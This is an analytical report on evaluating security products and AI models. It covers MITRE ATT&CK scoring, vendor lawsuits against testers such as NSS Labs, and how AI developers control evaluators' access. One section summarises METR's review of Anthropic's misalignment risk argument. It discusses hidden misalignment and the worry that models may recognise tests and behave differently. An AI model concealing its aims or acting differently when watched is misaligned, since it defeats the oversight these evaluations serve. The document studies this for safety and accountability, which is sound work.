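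To rank the products, a tester has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missing alert. Suppose a product earns one point for each step that raised an alert and loses *w* points for each false alarm, where *w* is how bad a false alarm is relative to a missing alert. B then scores 88 − 30*w*, and C scores 70 − *w*. B wins if *w* is below 18/29, or about 0.62, and C wins if it is above that. A can never win, because this formula gives no credit for steps that a product only logged.

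AV-Comparatives decides how much false alarms count when it lowers a product's award for raising too many. MITRE leaves buyers to decide how to weigh its results, and vendors then decide for many of them through advertisements.

This happened in the 2025 results, where CrowdStrike and Sophos both reported detecting 100% of the attacks. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that CrowdStrike produced only a handful of detections for each scenario, because it combined related alerts into single cases, while Sophos produced hundreds of alerts. Sophos's console might hide some of these, since many had medium or low severity. But Sophos, like Cybereason and Cynet, also blocked activity in a test where everything was harmless. The identical percentages don't show how much work each product would make for a customer's staff.

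### What the published counts left out

Shen and colleagues, at Northwestern University and Zhejiang University, reanalysed about 16,400 detections from the four rounds up to 2022. They thought that the lack of an official interpretation let vendors distort the results. CrowdStrike, for instance, had claimed 100% coverage of the 20 steps in the 2020 round. Those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of these and detected another 88 without raising an alarm. The researchers say the claim does not match MITRE's results. It may be literally true if detecting any part of a step counts as covering it, but then buyers learn very little from it.

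The researchers also measured several things that MITRE had not, including whether each product detected enough steps to reconstruct the attack. They drew the 2022 attack as a diagram, with an arrow from each step to the later steps that depended on it. They removed the steps each product had missed and checked whether the rest were still connected. The remaining steps were connected for 25 of the 30 products, at least on the operating systems that each product supported.

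A plain count of detections hides this because it gives every step equal weight. In this attack, a Windows program loaded a malicious file that carried out everything that followed. A product that missed this step could not easily connect the later damage to the original break-in. Missing another file, which Microsoft Word loaded, would not have broken any connection.

Shen and colleagues then looked at how quickly products blocked an attack. In two of the nine protection tests, 21 of the 22 products eventually blocked the attack, so the final results were identical. In one of these tests, 19 products had blocked it by the time it was obviously malicious. In the other, only about half had done so by that stage, and the rest did so only once the intruder was collecting information about the system. A customer would care about the difference, because an intruder can do a lot of damage in the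 meantime.

A third measure, which they called confidence, gives a product more credit for more informative alerts:

C = (4*T* + 3*A* + 2*G* + *L*) / 4*V*

*V* is the number of steps the product saw. *T*, *A* and *G* are the numbers of steps it identified at the technique, tactic and general levels, and *L* is the number it only logged. If a product saw 100 steps, identified the technique in 50 and only logged the other 50, its confidence would be (200 + 50) / 400, or 62.5%.

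The researchers admit they chose the weights by intuition. The formula also ignores steps a product did not see, so a product that saw only ten steps and explained all ten would get 100%. Their "quality" score, the share of seen steps that a product detected without delay or a change of settings, has the same weakness. Both scores are useful only alongside a count of the steps the product missed.

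Median confidence across techniques rose from 50% in the 2019 round to 72% in 2020 and about 88% in 2022. Products probably did improve, but vendors also had time to learn how to do well on MITRE's test, and the figures don't show how much of the rise came from each. Another result suggests caution about claims that a product "covers" a technique. Every product in the 2020 round detected the intruders packaging stolen data for removal, but only one of 30 did in 2022. The researchers attribute this to the completely different ways attackers can carry out the same technique.

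Even this reanalysis could not show how many false alarms the products raised, because MITRE had not published the figures. A product that flagged nearly everything as an attack could have done very well in those rounds.

### Why nobody should expect 100%

MITRE addressed this problem in 2024 by adding harmless background activity, tracking false positives and publishing the number of alerts each product raised. Forrester welcomed the change because some vendors' products had previously raised thousands of alerts in a single scenario.

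Forrester also explained that a perfect score should make buyers suspicious, because many ATT&CK techniques are things that honest employees do too. An intruder or an administrator may open a Unix shell to type commands. The catalogue lists AppleScript, a tool for automating tasks on Apple computers, as a technique, but MITRE also used it to generate harmless activity in the test. A product that raised an alert for every listed technique would overwhelm its users with false alarms. Forrester concluded that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only part of its results, using settings that no real customer could tolerate, or treating the exercise as a competition.

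According to Techzine, some vendors did choose such settings and turned all kinds of background noise into alerts. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates (*Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*). MITRE's new measurements exposed the problem, but a buyer who saw only the advertised detection rate would not have known about it.

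Forrester found that many security staff struggle to interpret MITRE's evaluations, partly because MITRE does not judge which outcomes are better. Forrester has a commercial interest in this problem. After the 2024 round, it released an interpretation of the results, a report charting them, and a tool for calculating what each product's alerts would cost a customer. MITRE's data is free, but buyers who lack the time to study it must pay someone else to do it or trust the vendors.

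### The vendors that left

The first round, in 2018, had 12 participants. By Shen and colleagues' count, the number rose to 21, then 29, and then 30 in 2022. Techzine counted 29 products in the 2023 round, but MITRE Engenuity counted 30 when it announced the results, so participation seems to have stayed at its peak of 30 for two rounds before falling to 11 in 2025.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks said they were skipping the 2025 round of the evaluations to concentrate on their products. None of them had obvious bad results in earlier rounds. Microsoft had used the evaluations to promote its product as recently as December 2024, and Shen and colleagues had placed the other two among the best performers. But a vendor that has already advertised a near-perfect result has little to gain from entering again and could do worse.

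Clancy agreed with the vendors that taking part uses a lot of staff time. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the vendor ManageEngine, pointed to the new alert counts, which are difficult to tune for, and to the addition of cloud systems in 2025. Trifiletti, writing for MITRE, attributed the changing number of participants to "the natural tempo of the program", but that is hard to believe when the number fell by almost two-thirds in two years.

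Other critics thought the results had become worthless as evidence. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and said vendors were spending heavily on publicity instead of security. His own company skipped the 2024 round, returned in 2025 and reported its perfect detection rate. Both complaints may be right. Preparing for the test was expensive, and a vendor that did the work honestly could not easily show buyers that it had done better than one that had simply set its product to raise more alerts.

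The change in who took part also makes the 2025 results look better than they should. In 2024, two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack, according to Techzine. In 2025, the average was almost 100%. Techzine attributes this to the weaker participants leaving, which would have raised the average even if no product had improved. A buyer looking at the 2025 results needs to find out which products are missing, and MITRE's results page has no 2025 results for those products.

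### PIVOT and MITRE's next round

SE Labs designed its PIVOT test to give buyers the comparison that MITRE declines to make. It first ran a private pilot with vendors including Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro. Testing for the public version began in July 2026 and was due to end in October. Poireault reports that SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027.

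Its testers imitate state hackers and criminals, and follow each attack from start to finish. The results will show whether a product noticed the attack, interrupted it before serious harm was possible, or noticed it but let the intruder go further. They should capture the delays that Shen and colleagues had to reconstruct themselves. SE Labs will also let analysts from the rival firms Forrester and Gartner examine the evidence before publication, so buyers do not have to rely on SE Labs alone.

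The private pilot creates a familiar problem, however, because a vendor could see how it did before deciding whether to enter the public test. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos were in the pilot and had confirmed by September that they were taking part in the public test, as had Fortinet. Poireault's list of public participants, which may be incomplete, includes neither Cisco nor Trend Micro. When the results come out, readers should compare the participants with those in the pilot.

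MITRE is changing its programme too. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) formed an independent advisory council for ATT&CK. The following month, MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertised a new round of evaluations with "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". The programme used to advertise that it had no scores. A common scoring method does not have to produce a ranking. Vendors and journalists could easily make one from the results, but they would all start from the same numbers.

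### METR's opinion of Anthropic's risk report

An AI evaluator that reviews a developer's argument about risk has even less to count than MITRE does. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In October, METR published an opinion on the part about misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July, though only as a best guess. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and some examples withheld from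 the public lowered their opinion of its monitoring.

These conclusions are consistent, because a model that cannot yet cause a catastrophe poses little risk of one, whatever its aims. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable, whereas good evidence about a model's aims or a company's safeguards might last longer. A one-word verdict of "low" would leave out the reason for it, which is most of what a reader needs to know about the next model.

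The missing evidence matters because the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends heavily on one of its eight main claims, that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. According to another of the claims, Anthropic's precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

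Anthropic supports that claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and its tests of their alignment. Each kind alone supports only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss a misaligned model one time in five. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. If both fail in the same cases, because the model recognises the tests, the second check adds nothing and the chance is still one in five. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

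METR called its review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

People can easily draw opposite lessons from such a document. A supporter of Anthropic could truthfully say that independent experts agree the risk is low, and a critic could truthfully say that they found the company's case far from adequate. MITRE's results have the same problem, but METR, unlike MITRE, states its own conclusion, so a reader who looks up the review can see what each side left out.

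Five days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not make all of its safety information public and wanted outsiders with deep access to publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" instead. On this view, the arrangement is working as intended when it produces a written opinion that disagrees with parts of the company's argument. But publishing the opinion does not oblige Anthropic to fix anything.

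In September, the blogger SE Gyges had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. If Gyges is right that METR is too close to Anthropic, readers should give less weight to its agreement that the risk is low, but more to its criticisms, because a friendly reviewer would have had reason to soften them. The objection about authority holds whether or not the two are too close.

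METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of AI doing AI research, and in May it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes Anthropic planned to make. The detailed opinion helped in a way a grade alone could not have, because METR explained what was wrong with Anthropic's argument.

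METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and again agreed that the risk was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by July. Someone who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk both times would have missed the most important findings.

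### The case for grades

Few people will read reviews like these, and fewer will compare reviews of several companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, tries to reach the public with its AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven developers on evidence in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−.

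A journalist can report these grades in a sentence, and a legislator can see at once that the experts thought no company was doing well. Grades also encourage competition. A company that gets a C− can see that a rival got a C+ and look for the reasons, and its employees and investors can ask about them. METR's reviews of Anthropic put no such pressure on developers that have not asked for a review. Anthropic may even look worse than a more secretive rival, because it gave METR material to criticise.

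If evaluators refuse to summarise their findings, other people will. Vendors have summarised MITRE's results every year, each in the way that suits it. A tester that gives its own verdict can at least include bad news that vendors would leave out, as NSS Labs did when it rated some products "caution".

But an overall grade depends on weights that reasonable people could dispute, like the value of *w* in the invented example. None of the seven companies in the July 2025 index scored above a D for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for preventing AI from causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Anthropic's overall C+ therefore averaged a D or worse in the area the institute cares about most with better marks elsewhere. Someone worried mainly about extinction would rank the companies differently from someone worried about fraud or harm to children.

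The index also relies largely on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a developer can improve its grade by releasing more documents, which is useful but does not make its models safer. A C+ rates a company against a standard for good practice and does not give the probability of a disaster, which METR tried to judge.

AV-Comparatives' limits on false alarms partly solve the problem of averages, because a product that exceeds them can't make up for it with excellent detection. An AI index could use the same rule, so that a company that failed in any area that could lead to a catastrophe could not get a good overall grade. The institute would still have to decide which areas those were, but readers could see the decision and dispute it.

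Financial auditors have another solution, which might suit METR better. They choose from a few standard opinions whose meanings investors know. A clean opinion means the accounts are fair, a qualified one that they are fair except for a stated problem, and an adverse one that they are misleading. An auditor that could not get enough evidence gives no opinion and issues a disclaimer, which investors do not mistake for approval.

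METR could put a similar summary at the top of each review, with separate verdicts on the level of risk and the strength of the developer's evidence. In October, Anthropic would have received "probably low" for risk and "inadequate" for evidence. A company could still quote only the verdict it liked, but anyone who had seen both verdicts in reviews of other developers would know that one was missing.

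## Lawsuits and licence terms used against security testers

A vendor that expects a bad result can try to prevent the test or keep the result private, usually by relying on the licence. A paying customer normally gets permission to use software on the vendor's conditions, which may forbid comparing the product with a rival's, publishing measurements without approval, or letting anyone else use the copy. If the customer breaks these conditions, the vendor can cancel the licence or sue. A laboratory that borrows a customer's copy may never have agreed to the licence, but the vendor can still accuse it of inducing the customer to break the contract.

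### The DeWitt clause

The best-known ban of this kind comes from databases. In 1981, David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin wanted to measure an experimental database he was building, but no standard test existed. He wrote one with his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, ran it on several products and published the results by product name. Oracle's was very slow. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, quotes DeWitt as recalling that Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, telephoned DeWitt's department head and said, "You have to fire this guy."

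The university kept DeWitt, but Oracle began to forbid customers to publish benchmarks of its databases. Most of its competitors copied this "DeWitt clause", though IBM still had none in 2002. Microsoft's licence for its SQL Server database required customers to get written approval before disclosing a benchmark result to anyone else, as Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* points out. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) explained why the company was dropping its own ban, and blamed such clauses for the many published comparisons that don't name the products. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors still restrict comparisons.

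If DeWitt is right about why his test succeeded, anonymous results are much less useful. He recalls in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that naming the products set off "benchmark wars", in which every vendor published new figures with each release. Vendors had to fix the weaknesses he had exposed, and the large differences between products in 1983 gradually disappeared. Some of that would probably have happened anyway in a young market, but two later benchmarks, which measured how databases handled many users at once, offer a rough comparison. Their designers wanted to avoid another fight, so they tested only one system with each, and vendors ignored both benchmarks. DeWitt concluded that "being gun shy was a mistake", though he thought it also hurt the benchmarks that neither reduced a system's performance to a single number.

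### People v. Network Associates

Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software and a firewall called Gauntlet, printed a similar ban on many of its disks and on its download page. Under the heading "rules and regulations", it told customers not to disclose benchmark results without written approval and not to publish reviews without consent.

In July 1999, the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls. Network Associates had apparently refused its request to include Gauntlet, but the magazine published the review anyway. Gauntlet did badly, and the company protested, quoting its licence's ban on reviews without permission. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began an investigation. In September 2001 the company's lawyers told him that it had stopped using the clause and had never enforced it, but his office found similar language still in use the following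 January, and he sued.

The New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, ruled for the state in January 2003. FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc.* reproduces the decision. Judge Marilyn Shafer agreed with the company that "rules and regulations" on the label plainly meant the rules printed underneath. But the label also had an instruction to read the licence agreement, which contained no ban on reviews and had a clause saying it was the entire contract. A customer who read both might reasonably conclude that the ban came from a law or some outside authority. The wording could therefore deceive people, which was enough for an injunction under New York law, even without proof that anyone had been deceived.

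Shafer permanently barred Network Associates from selling software with that wording. She also ordered it to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before using any other wording to restrict the publication of tests or reviews, and to state under oath how many copies it had sold with the clause. Spitzer sought a penalty of 50 cents per copy, but Shafer put off setting the penalty until she had the number of copies.

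Spitzer's office had argued that the ban on reviews was illegal in itself, but the judge did not go that far, according to FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), a commentary by three lawyers. A vendor that stated the same ban plainly in its licence agreement might have won. Network Associates said it would appeal.

Vendors defend such clauses by arguing that a tester who has to ask first will get the current version and the right documentation. AMTSO later made much the same argument for giving vendors notice of a test. The argument supports asking testers to check with the vendor, but not giving the vendor a veto over the results. Network Associates had already adopted replacement wording that only asked testers to check.

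### Cylance and the laboratories

By 2016 the vendors quarrelling with testers were mostly newcomers. Cylance and CrowdStrike sold what they called next-generation products, which relied heavily on machine learning. Cylance claimed that most independent tests favoured older products, whose vendors collected huge numbers of known malicious files. An anonymous tester quoted in SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* partly agreed. He accepted that samples taken from shared collections could put Cylance at a disadvantage, but he thought that most laboratories found their own samples and that the disadvantage was of Cylance's "own making".

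AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas had trouble obtaining Cylance's product for testing. They asked two dealers, one in Italy and one in Austria, but neither could get a licence. A third party eventually gave them access. The laboratories paid for the test themselves and published the results in *Product Comparative Test* (2016). Cylance protected the computer against 92% of 110 pieces of malware then circulating on the internet, and Kaspersky protected it against 98%.

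The laboratories also launched 40 exploits, attacks that use flaws in other programs to get into a computer. The summary table gives Cylance 63% "protected" and 37% "missed", against 94% and 6% for Kaspersky. These figures are really points. A product earned five points for stopping an attack before any malicious code ran, four for stopping it after that but before the main malware started, and none otherwise. Cylance stopped ten attacks early and 19 late, so it scored

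(10 × 5 + 19 × 4) / (40 × 5) = 63%

although it had protected the computer in 29 of the 40 cases, or 72.5%. Kaspersky had done so in 39. The order of the two products stays the same, but anyone who read only the summary would think Cylance had missed 37% of the attacks when it had missed 27.5%. Cylance would probably have noticed the label if it had seen the report before publication.

Cylance accused AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas of bias, extortion and software piracy in a series of blog posts, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Cylance accuses AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas of fraud and software piracy*. In their *Comparison of "Next-Generation" Security Products* (2016), the two laboratories complained that a few vendors of such products would not sell to them and might cancel a licence without a refund if they suspected that a laboratory had bought it anonymously.

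Cylance had more success against a rival vendor. At roadshows it ran live comparisons in which its own product caught nearly everything and others did poorly. Sophos accused Cylance of switching off the default protections in Sophos's product beforehand, and posted a video of its own comparison on YouTube. Sophos's *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016) claims that Cylance then contacted the reseller that had supplied Sophos with the Cylance product, raised the licence terms and threatened "retribution" unless Sophos withdrew the video. The reseller feared a lawsuit and asked Sophos to take the video down, which Sophos did. This is a competitor's account, and iTnews's *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating* reported the threat only as an allegation. Sophos also complained that Cylance's demonstrations violated the licences of the competing products, so Cylance was not the only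 vendor with restrictive terms.

Critics still said that Cylance allowed only tests it could control. Peter Stelzhammer of AV-Comparatives said the company trusted only sponsored tests in which it could "dictate the methodology" (Low 2017, republishing an Ars Technica report). Cylance also gave potential customers malware to test with. Its product flagged all 48 files in one such set, but an engineer who inspected them more closely found that seven were harmless. Cylance replied that the packers it used to disguise known malware sometimes broke the malware.

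Yet Cylance took part in NSS Labs' public test in early 2017. It scored 99.69%, came third of 13 and issued a press release about its "Recommended" rating. A vendor's attitude to outside testing may depend a lot on how well it expects to do.

### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs on 11 April 2016 to test Falcon, its endpoint product, in private. The contract barred NSS Labs from keeping CrowdStrike's confidential information for use in a public test, and from releasing information about the product without written approval. CrowdStrike thought NSS Labs did the work badly, partly because the tests had treated harmless programs such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS Labs tested again, and in January 2017, while the two companies were discussing a third round, it told CrowdStrike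 that it would also test Falcon publicly.

CrowdStrike refused to take part in NSS Labs' test and told NSS Labs not to use its software. NSS Labs got a copy through a reseller, Constellation. CrowdStrike's standard terms forbade customers to let third parties use the product and prohibited "any competitive analysis" of it. CrowdStrike discovered the account NSS Labs was using and cut off access before the test was complete.

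NSS Labs planned to present its results on 14 February at the RSA Conference, a large annual gathering of the security industry. Four days earlier, CrowdStrike sued in federal court in Delaware and asked for an emergency order barring NSS Labs from using Falcon in any public test and from publishing anything about CrowdStrike, its software or its technology. CrowdStrike also wanted its software back. It said publicly that it had not yet seen the results.

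The judge refused the order on 13 February. His reasons, given in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (US District Court for the District of Delaware), follow the four things a company must show to get one.

CrowdStrike had to be likely to win its case, and the judge doubted that it would. He saw no convincing evidence that NSS Labs had used anything from the private tests in the public one. NSS Labs might have broken the contract by failing to return or destroy the earlier software, but money could compensate CrowdStrike for that. NSS Labs said it had never had to click through the licence terms for the reseller's copy, and the judge had no evidence that it knew what Constellation had agreed to. Any breach of that contract was by Constellation and had already happened. The report did not reveal trade secrets, because NSS Labs had only observed how Falcon responded to attacks.

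CrowdStrike also had to show that publication would do it irreparable harm, but the judge said the company could publicly correct any mistakes. He thought NSS Labs had more to lose than CrowdStrike, because a tester could hardly stay in business if every vendor that questioned its methods could stop its reports. Buyers do not care about last year's products, so a delay could also make the results worthless.

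The judge cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a federal law that voids terms in standard-form contracts barring customers from reviewing a product or assessing its performance. He used the Act as evidence that the public has an interest in such assessments, but did not rule that it voided CrowdStrike's ban on competitive analysis. He thought that if NSS Labs was wrong, CrowdStrike's rebuttal would help buyers decide how far to trust the laboratory in future.

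NSS Labs published its results the next day. It gave Falcon 74.17% and a "caution" rating, while Cylance, SentinelOne and Invincea all scored above 99%. *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*, in the Orange County Business Journal, reports that Falcon came 12th of 13 and that the full comparison was priced at $2,500. NSS Labs admitted that the rating "may have been different" if Falcon had completed the test.

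The judge had refused only the emergency order, so the lawsuit continued and the informative public argument he hoped for did not take place. NSS Labs' chief executive, Vikram Phatak, said in SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017) that the suit limited what the company could say and kept it from "debating the facts publicly".

The two companies settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS Labs withdrew the Falcon results and apologised. It said that its testing had been "incomplete and the product was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled", and that the results were inaccurate and below its standards for publication.

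These events can be read as a vendor's attempt to suppress a bad result. CrowdStrike asked for a ban on publishing anything about it, which went far beyond correcting a faulty test. It also interrupted the test and then complained that the results were incomplete. After two years of litigation, a small laboratory might have signed almost any apology to end the case, and the public does not know what NSS Labs got in return.

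The other reading is that NSS Labs published and sold a faulty result. It knew in February 2017 that the test was unfinished, but it still published a score to two decimal places and advised buyers against the product. If Falcon's prevention features were off, the score was a poor measure of how well Falcon could prevent an attack. The apology may have been a condition of the settlement, but it describes a specific technical error, and admitting one is bad for business when a company sells test results.

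Both readings are probably right. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev said at the time that in fights like this one "both sides are in the wrong". CrowdStrike had a legitimate complaint about the test, but the remedy it chose would have silenced sound criticism too. Its refusal to cooperate also made a configuration error more likely. NSS Labs could have left Falcon unrated and reported that CrowdStrike had cut off the test, which would have been accurate and unflattering to CrowdStrike.

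### The antitrust suit

In September 2018, while that case was still going on, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO in federal court in California. It accused them of a group boycott, which is an agreement among competitors not to do business with someone. A vendor is generally free to refuse a tester on its own, but agreeing with other vendors to do so may violate antitrust law.

According to NSS Labs, the boycott began at a meeting of vendors that CrowdStrike's chief technology officer organised in San Francisco in February 2017, the month of the Falcon report. NSS Labs alleged that the vendors agreed that AMTSO would write a testing standard and that they would refuse to deal with any tester that did not follow it. It also alleged that they agreed to use licences that banned comparative testing and stopped customers from lending their copies to testers.

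NSS Labs alleged that Mark Kennedy of Symantec emailed AMTSO's members in May 2018, the month they approved the standard, to say that Symantec would not deal with a testing company that did not follow it. It also alleged that other vendors announced the same policy at a meeting two days later. NSS Labs was an AMTSO member but would not follow the standard. It objected mainly to sending vendors a test plan in advance, which it thought would let them prepare their products for the particular threats in the test.

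AMTSO replied that it had only adopted a voluntary standard by a vote of its members. It sells no security products and hires no testers, so it could not withhold business from NSS Labs. It also invoked a 2004 law that bars courts from treating a standards body's work on standards as illegal "per se". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including some boycotts, as illegal per se, which means that the plaintiff does not have to prove any damage to competition. Under the 2004 law, a court has to weigh the actual effects of the standards work on competition.

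In June 2019 the US Department of Justice, which was not a party to the case, argued in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) that the protection belongs only to bodies whose procedures include a "balance of interests", so that no single group dominates. Congress had reasoned that an organisation representing a cross-section of an industry was unlikely to be used against competition. AMTSO had conceded in its court papers that it had more vendors than testers as members. The department pointed out that other safeguards mean little in such a body. For example, a rule that 70% of members must agree does not protect a minority if one group has 70% of the votes. On this argument, the large majority that approved AMTSO's standard would not show that testers had agreed to it.

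The department wanted AMTSO to prove with evidence that it qualified for the protection, and asked the judge to put off the question until then. It did not say that a boycott had taken place or that AMTSO had definitely lost its protection. AMTSO's lawyers objected that this would make the law nearly useless. They warned in Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* that standards bodies, which often have small budgets and volunteer directors, would have to go to trial to establish a protection meant to spare them a trial. The department's position seems better for a body whose standard governs how outsiders test its own members' products, although it does burden such bodies.

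Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the complaint on 13 August 2019 without deciding whether the law protected AMTSO. In *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she found that NSS Labs had not alleged enough facts to support its claims:

- Nothing in the complaint tied ESET to a conspiracy. ESET had in fact voted against the standard.
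- AMTSO had adopted a standard that nobody was obliged to follow, and NSS Labs was still testing without it.
- The standard gave a plausible reason for better communication between testers and vendors, so the court could not treat the alleged boycott as illegal per se.
- NSS Labs had not properly defined the markets affected or shown that the vendors had power in them. It was unclear whether Symantec and ESET were 1% or 100% of its potential customers among vendors.
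- NSS Labs suggested that licence terms kept it from testing Symantec's and ESET's products, but gave no specific facts.

At this stage, Symantec had not disputed that the complaint described a conspiracy, but it argued that the claims failed anyway. CrowdStrike was no longer a defendant because its settlement with NSS Labs also covered this suit.

Freeman allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint with more facts. It filed a new complaint on 31 August, and the defendants again asked her to dismiss it. On 3 December, the day before its reply was due, NSS Labs withdrew the case, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec. NSS Labs said that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced and that vendors were working better with testers. An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit" in SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit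 against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*.

AMTSO then tried to recover its legal fees under a California law against suits meant to silence people. In *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc.* (2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the attempt that April because AMTSO had asked it to strike out NSS Labs' state-law claims only if the judge refused to dismiss the case, and she had never refused. The ruling therefore does not settle whether the suit had any merit. NSS Labs had withdrawn the suit "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again, but the company closed that October, and no court ever decided whether a boycott took place.

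### Which tests the threats stopped

None of these vendors persuaded a court to block a report. Network World Fusion, AV-Comparatives, MRG Effitas and NSS Labs all published despite a vendor's objections. Sophos's video was the only comparison that disappeared soon after publication, and by Sophos's account, pressure on a reseller was enough to remove it. A reseller is easier to pressure than a laboratory because it depends on the vendor for its stock and gains little from the test.

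NSS Labs won in court in February 2017 but ended up worse off. It paid for two years of litigation, gave up its test result and damaged its reputation. The settlement was confidential, so the amount of money that changed hands is not public. By the time it settled, NSS Labs had also become more cautious about publishing bad results. Its 2019 test of endpoint products withheld the names of vendors that got low scores and "caution" ratings. Its new chief executive, Jason Brvenik, called this a "promote, not demote" approach. He did not attribute it to the lawsuits, and NSS Labs had other reasons to prefer it, since it sold vendors the right to advertise good results. But buyers could no longer learn from NSS Labs which products to avoid, which is roughly what CrowdStrike had asked a judge for two years earlier.

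The tests that nobody ran are harder to count. The lawyers who wrote about the Network Associates case mention testers who gave in to vendors' warnings, and publications that left products out of comparisons because the manufacturer refused to supply a copy, citing its ban on benchmarks. Neither kind of case leaves a court record, so the published disputes probably understate how effectively such clauses deter testing. They also overrepresent testers with the money and stubbornness to fight.

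A tester's legal risk also depends on where it works. AV-Comparatives says one vendor tried to stop a report by publicly announcing that it would sue one of the laboratory's partners. In *Malware in the media*, the laboratory says it takes such threats "with a big spoon of salt" because Austrian law protects tests that serve consumers, whatever the licence says. It did worry that vendors claiming copyright in any test of their products might be able to demand a report's removal from American websites without going to court, but it had not yet seen a vendor try.

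Vendors can now also stop a test without getting a court order or pressuring a reseller. A firewall that Network Associates sold on a disk in 1999 would keep working even if the company objected to a review. Falcon depends on CrowdStrike's servers, so CrowdStrike could end NSS Labs' test by suspending one account. Most leading AI models also run on their developers' servers, so the developers can do the same.

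## How AI developers control what evaluators can see and say

CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs because NSS Labs already had a copy of Falcon and results to publish. An AI developer seldom needs to sue to block an evaluation before release, because an unreleased model runs only on computers the developer controls. A developer that dislikes what an evaluator wrote about one model can refuse access to the next without giving a reason.

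There is little public evidence that developers have used their control over evaluators to punish criticism, and some evidence that Anthropic has not. After METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised Anthropic's case in May 2026, the company kept working with METR. METR lists its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published that September, as a partnership, and Anthropic gave METR more access in October.

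That is one developer, though, and it wants a reputation for safety. All 12 partnership reports on METR's list concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta did take part, with those two companies, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally. If a developer quietly cancelled a test, or an evaluator softened a report to keep its access, outsiders would probably never find out. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

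### Terms of use for released models

Anyone can pay to use a released model, but customers have to accept the developer's terms. These commonly forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which testers have to do to evaluate them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported that these terms and their enforcement made some researchers afraid of losing their accounts or being sued.

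A developer can often obstruct an evaluation just by suspending the evaluator's account. In January 2024, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen described in IEEE Spectrum how they got the image generator Midjourney to produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and banned him again when he opened another account. He published anyway, but a researcher who needs thousands of queries could not easily work under repeated bans. A developer that lets people download its model, as DeepSeek does, gives up this control.

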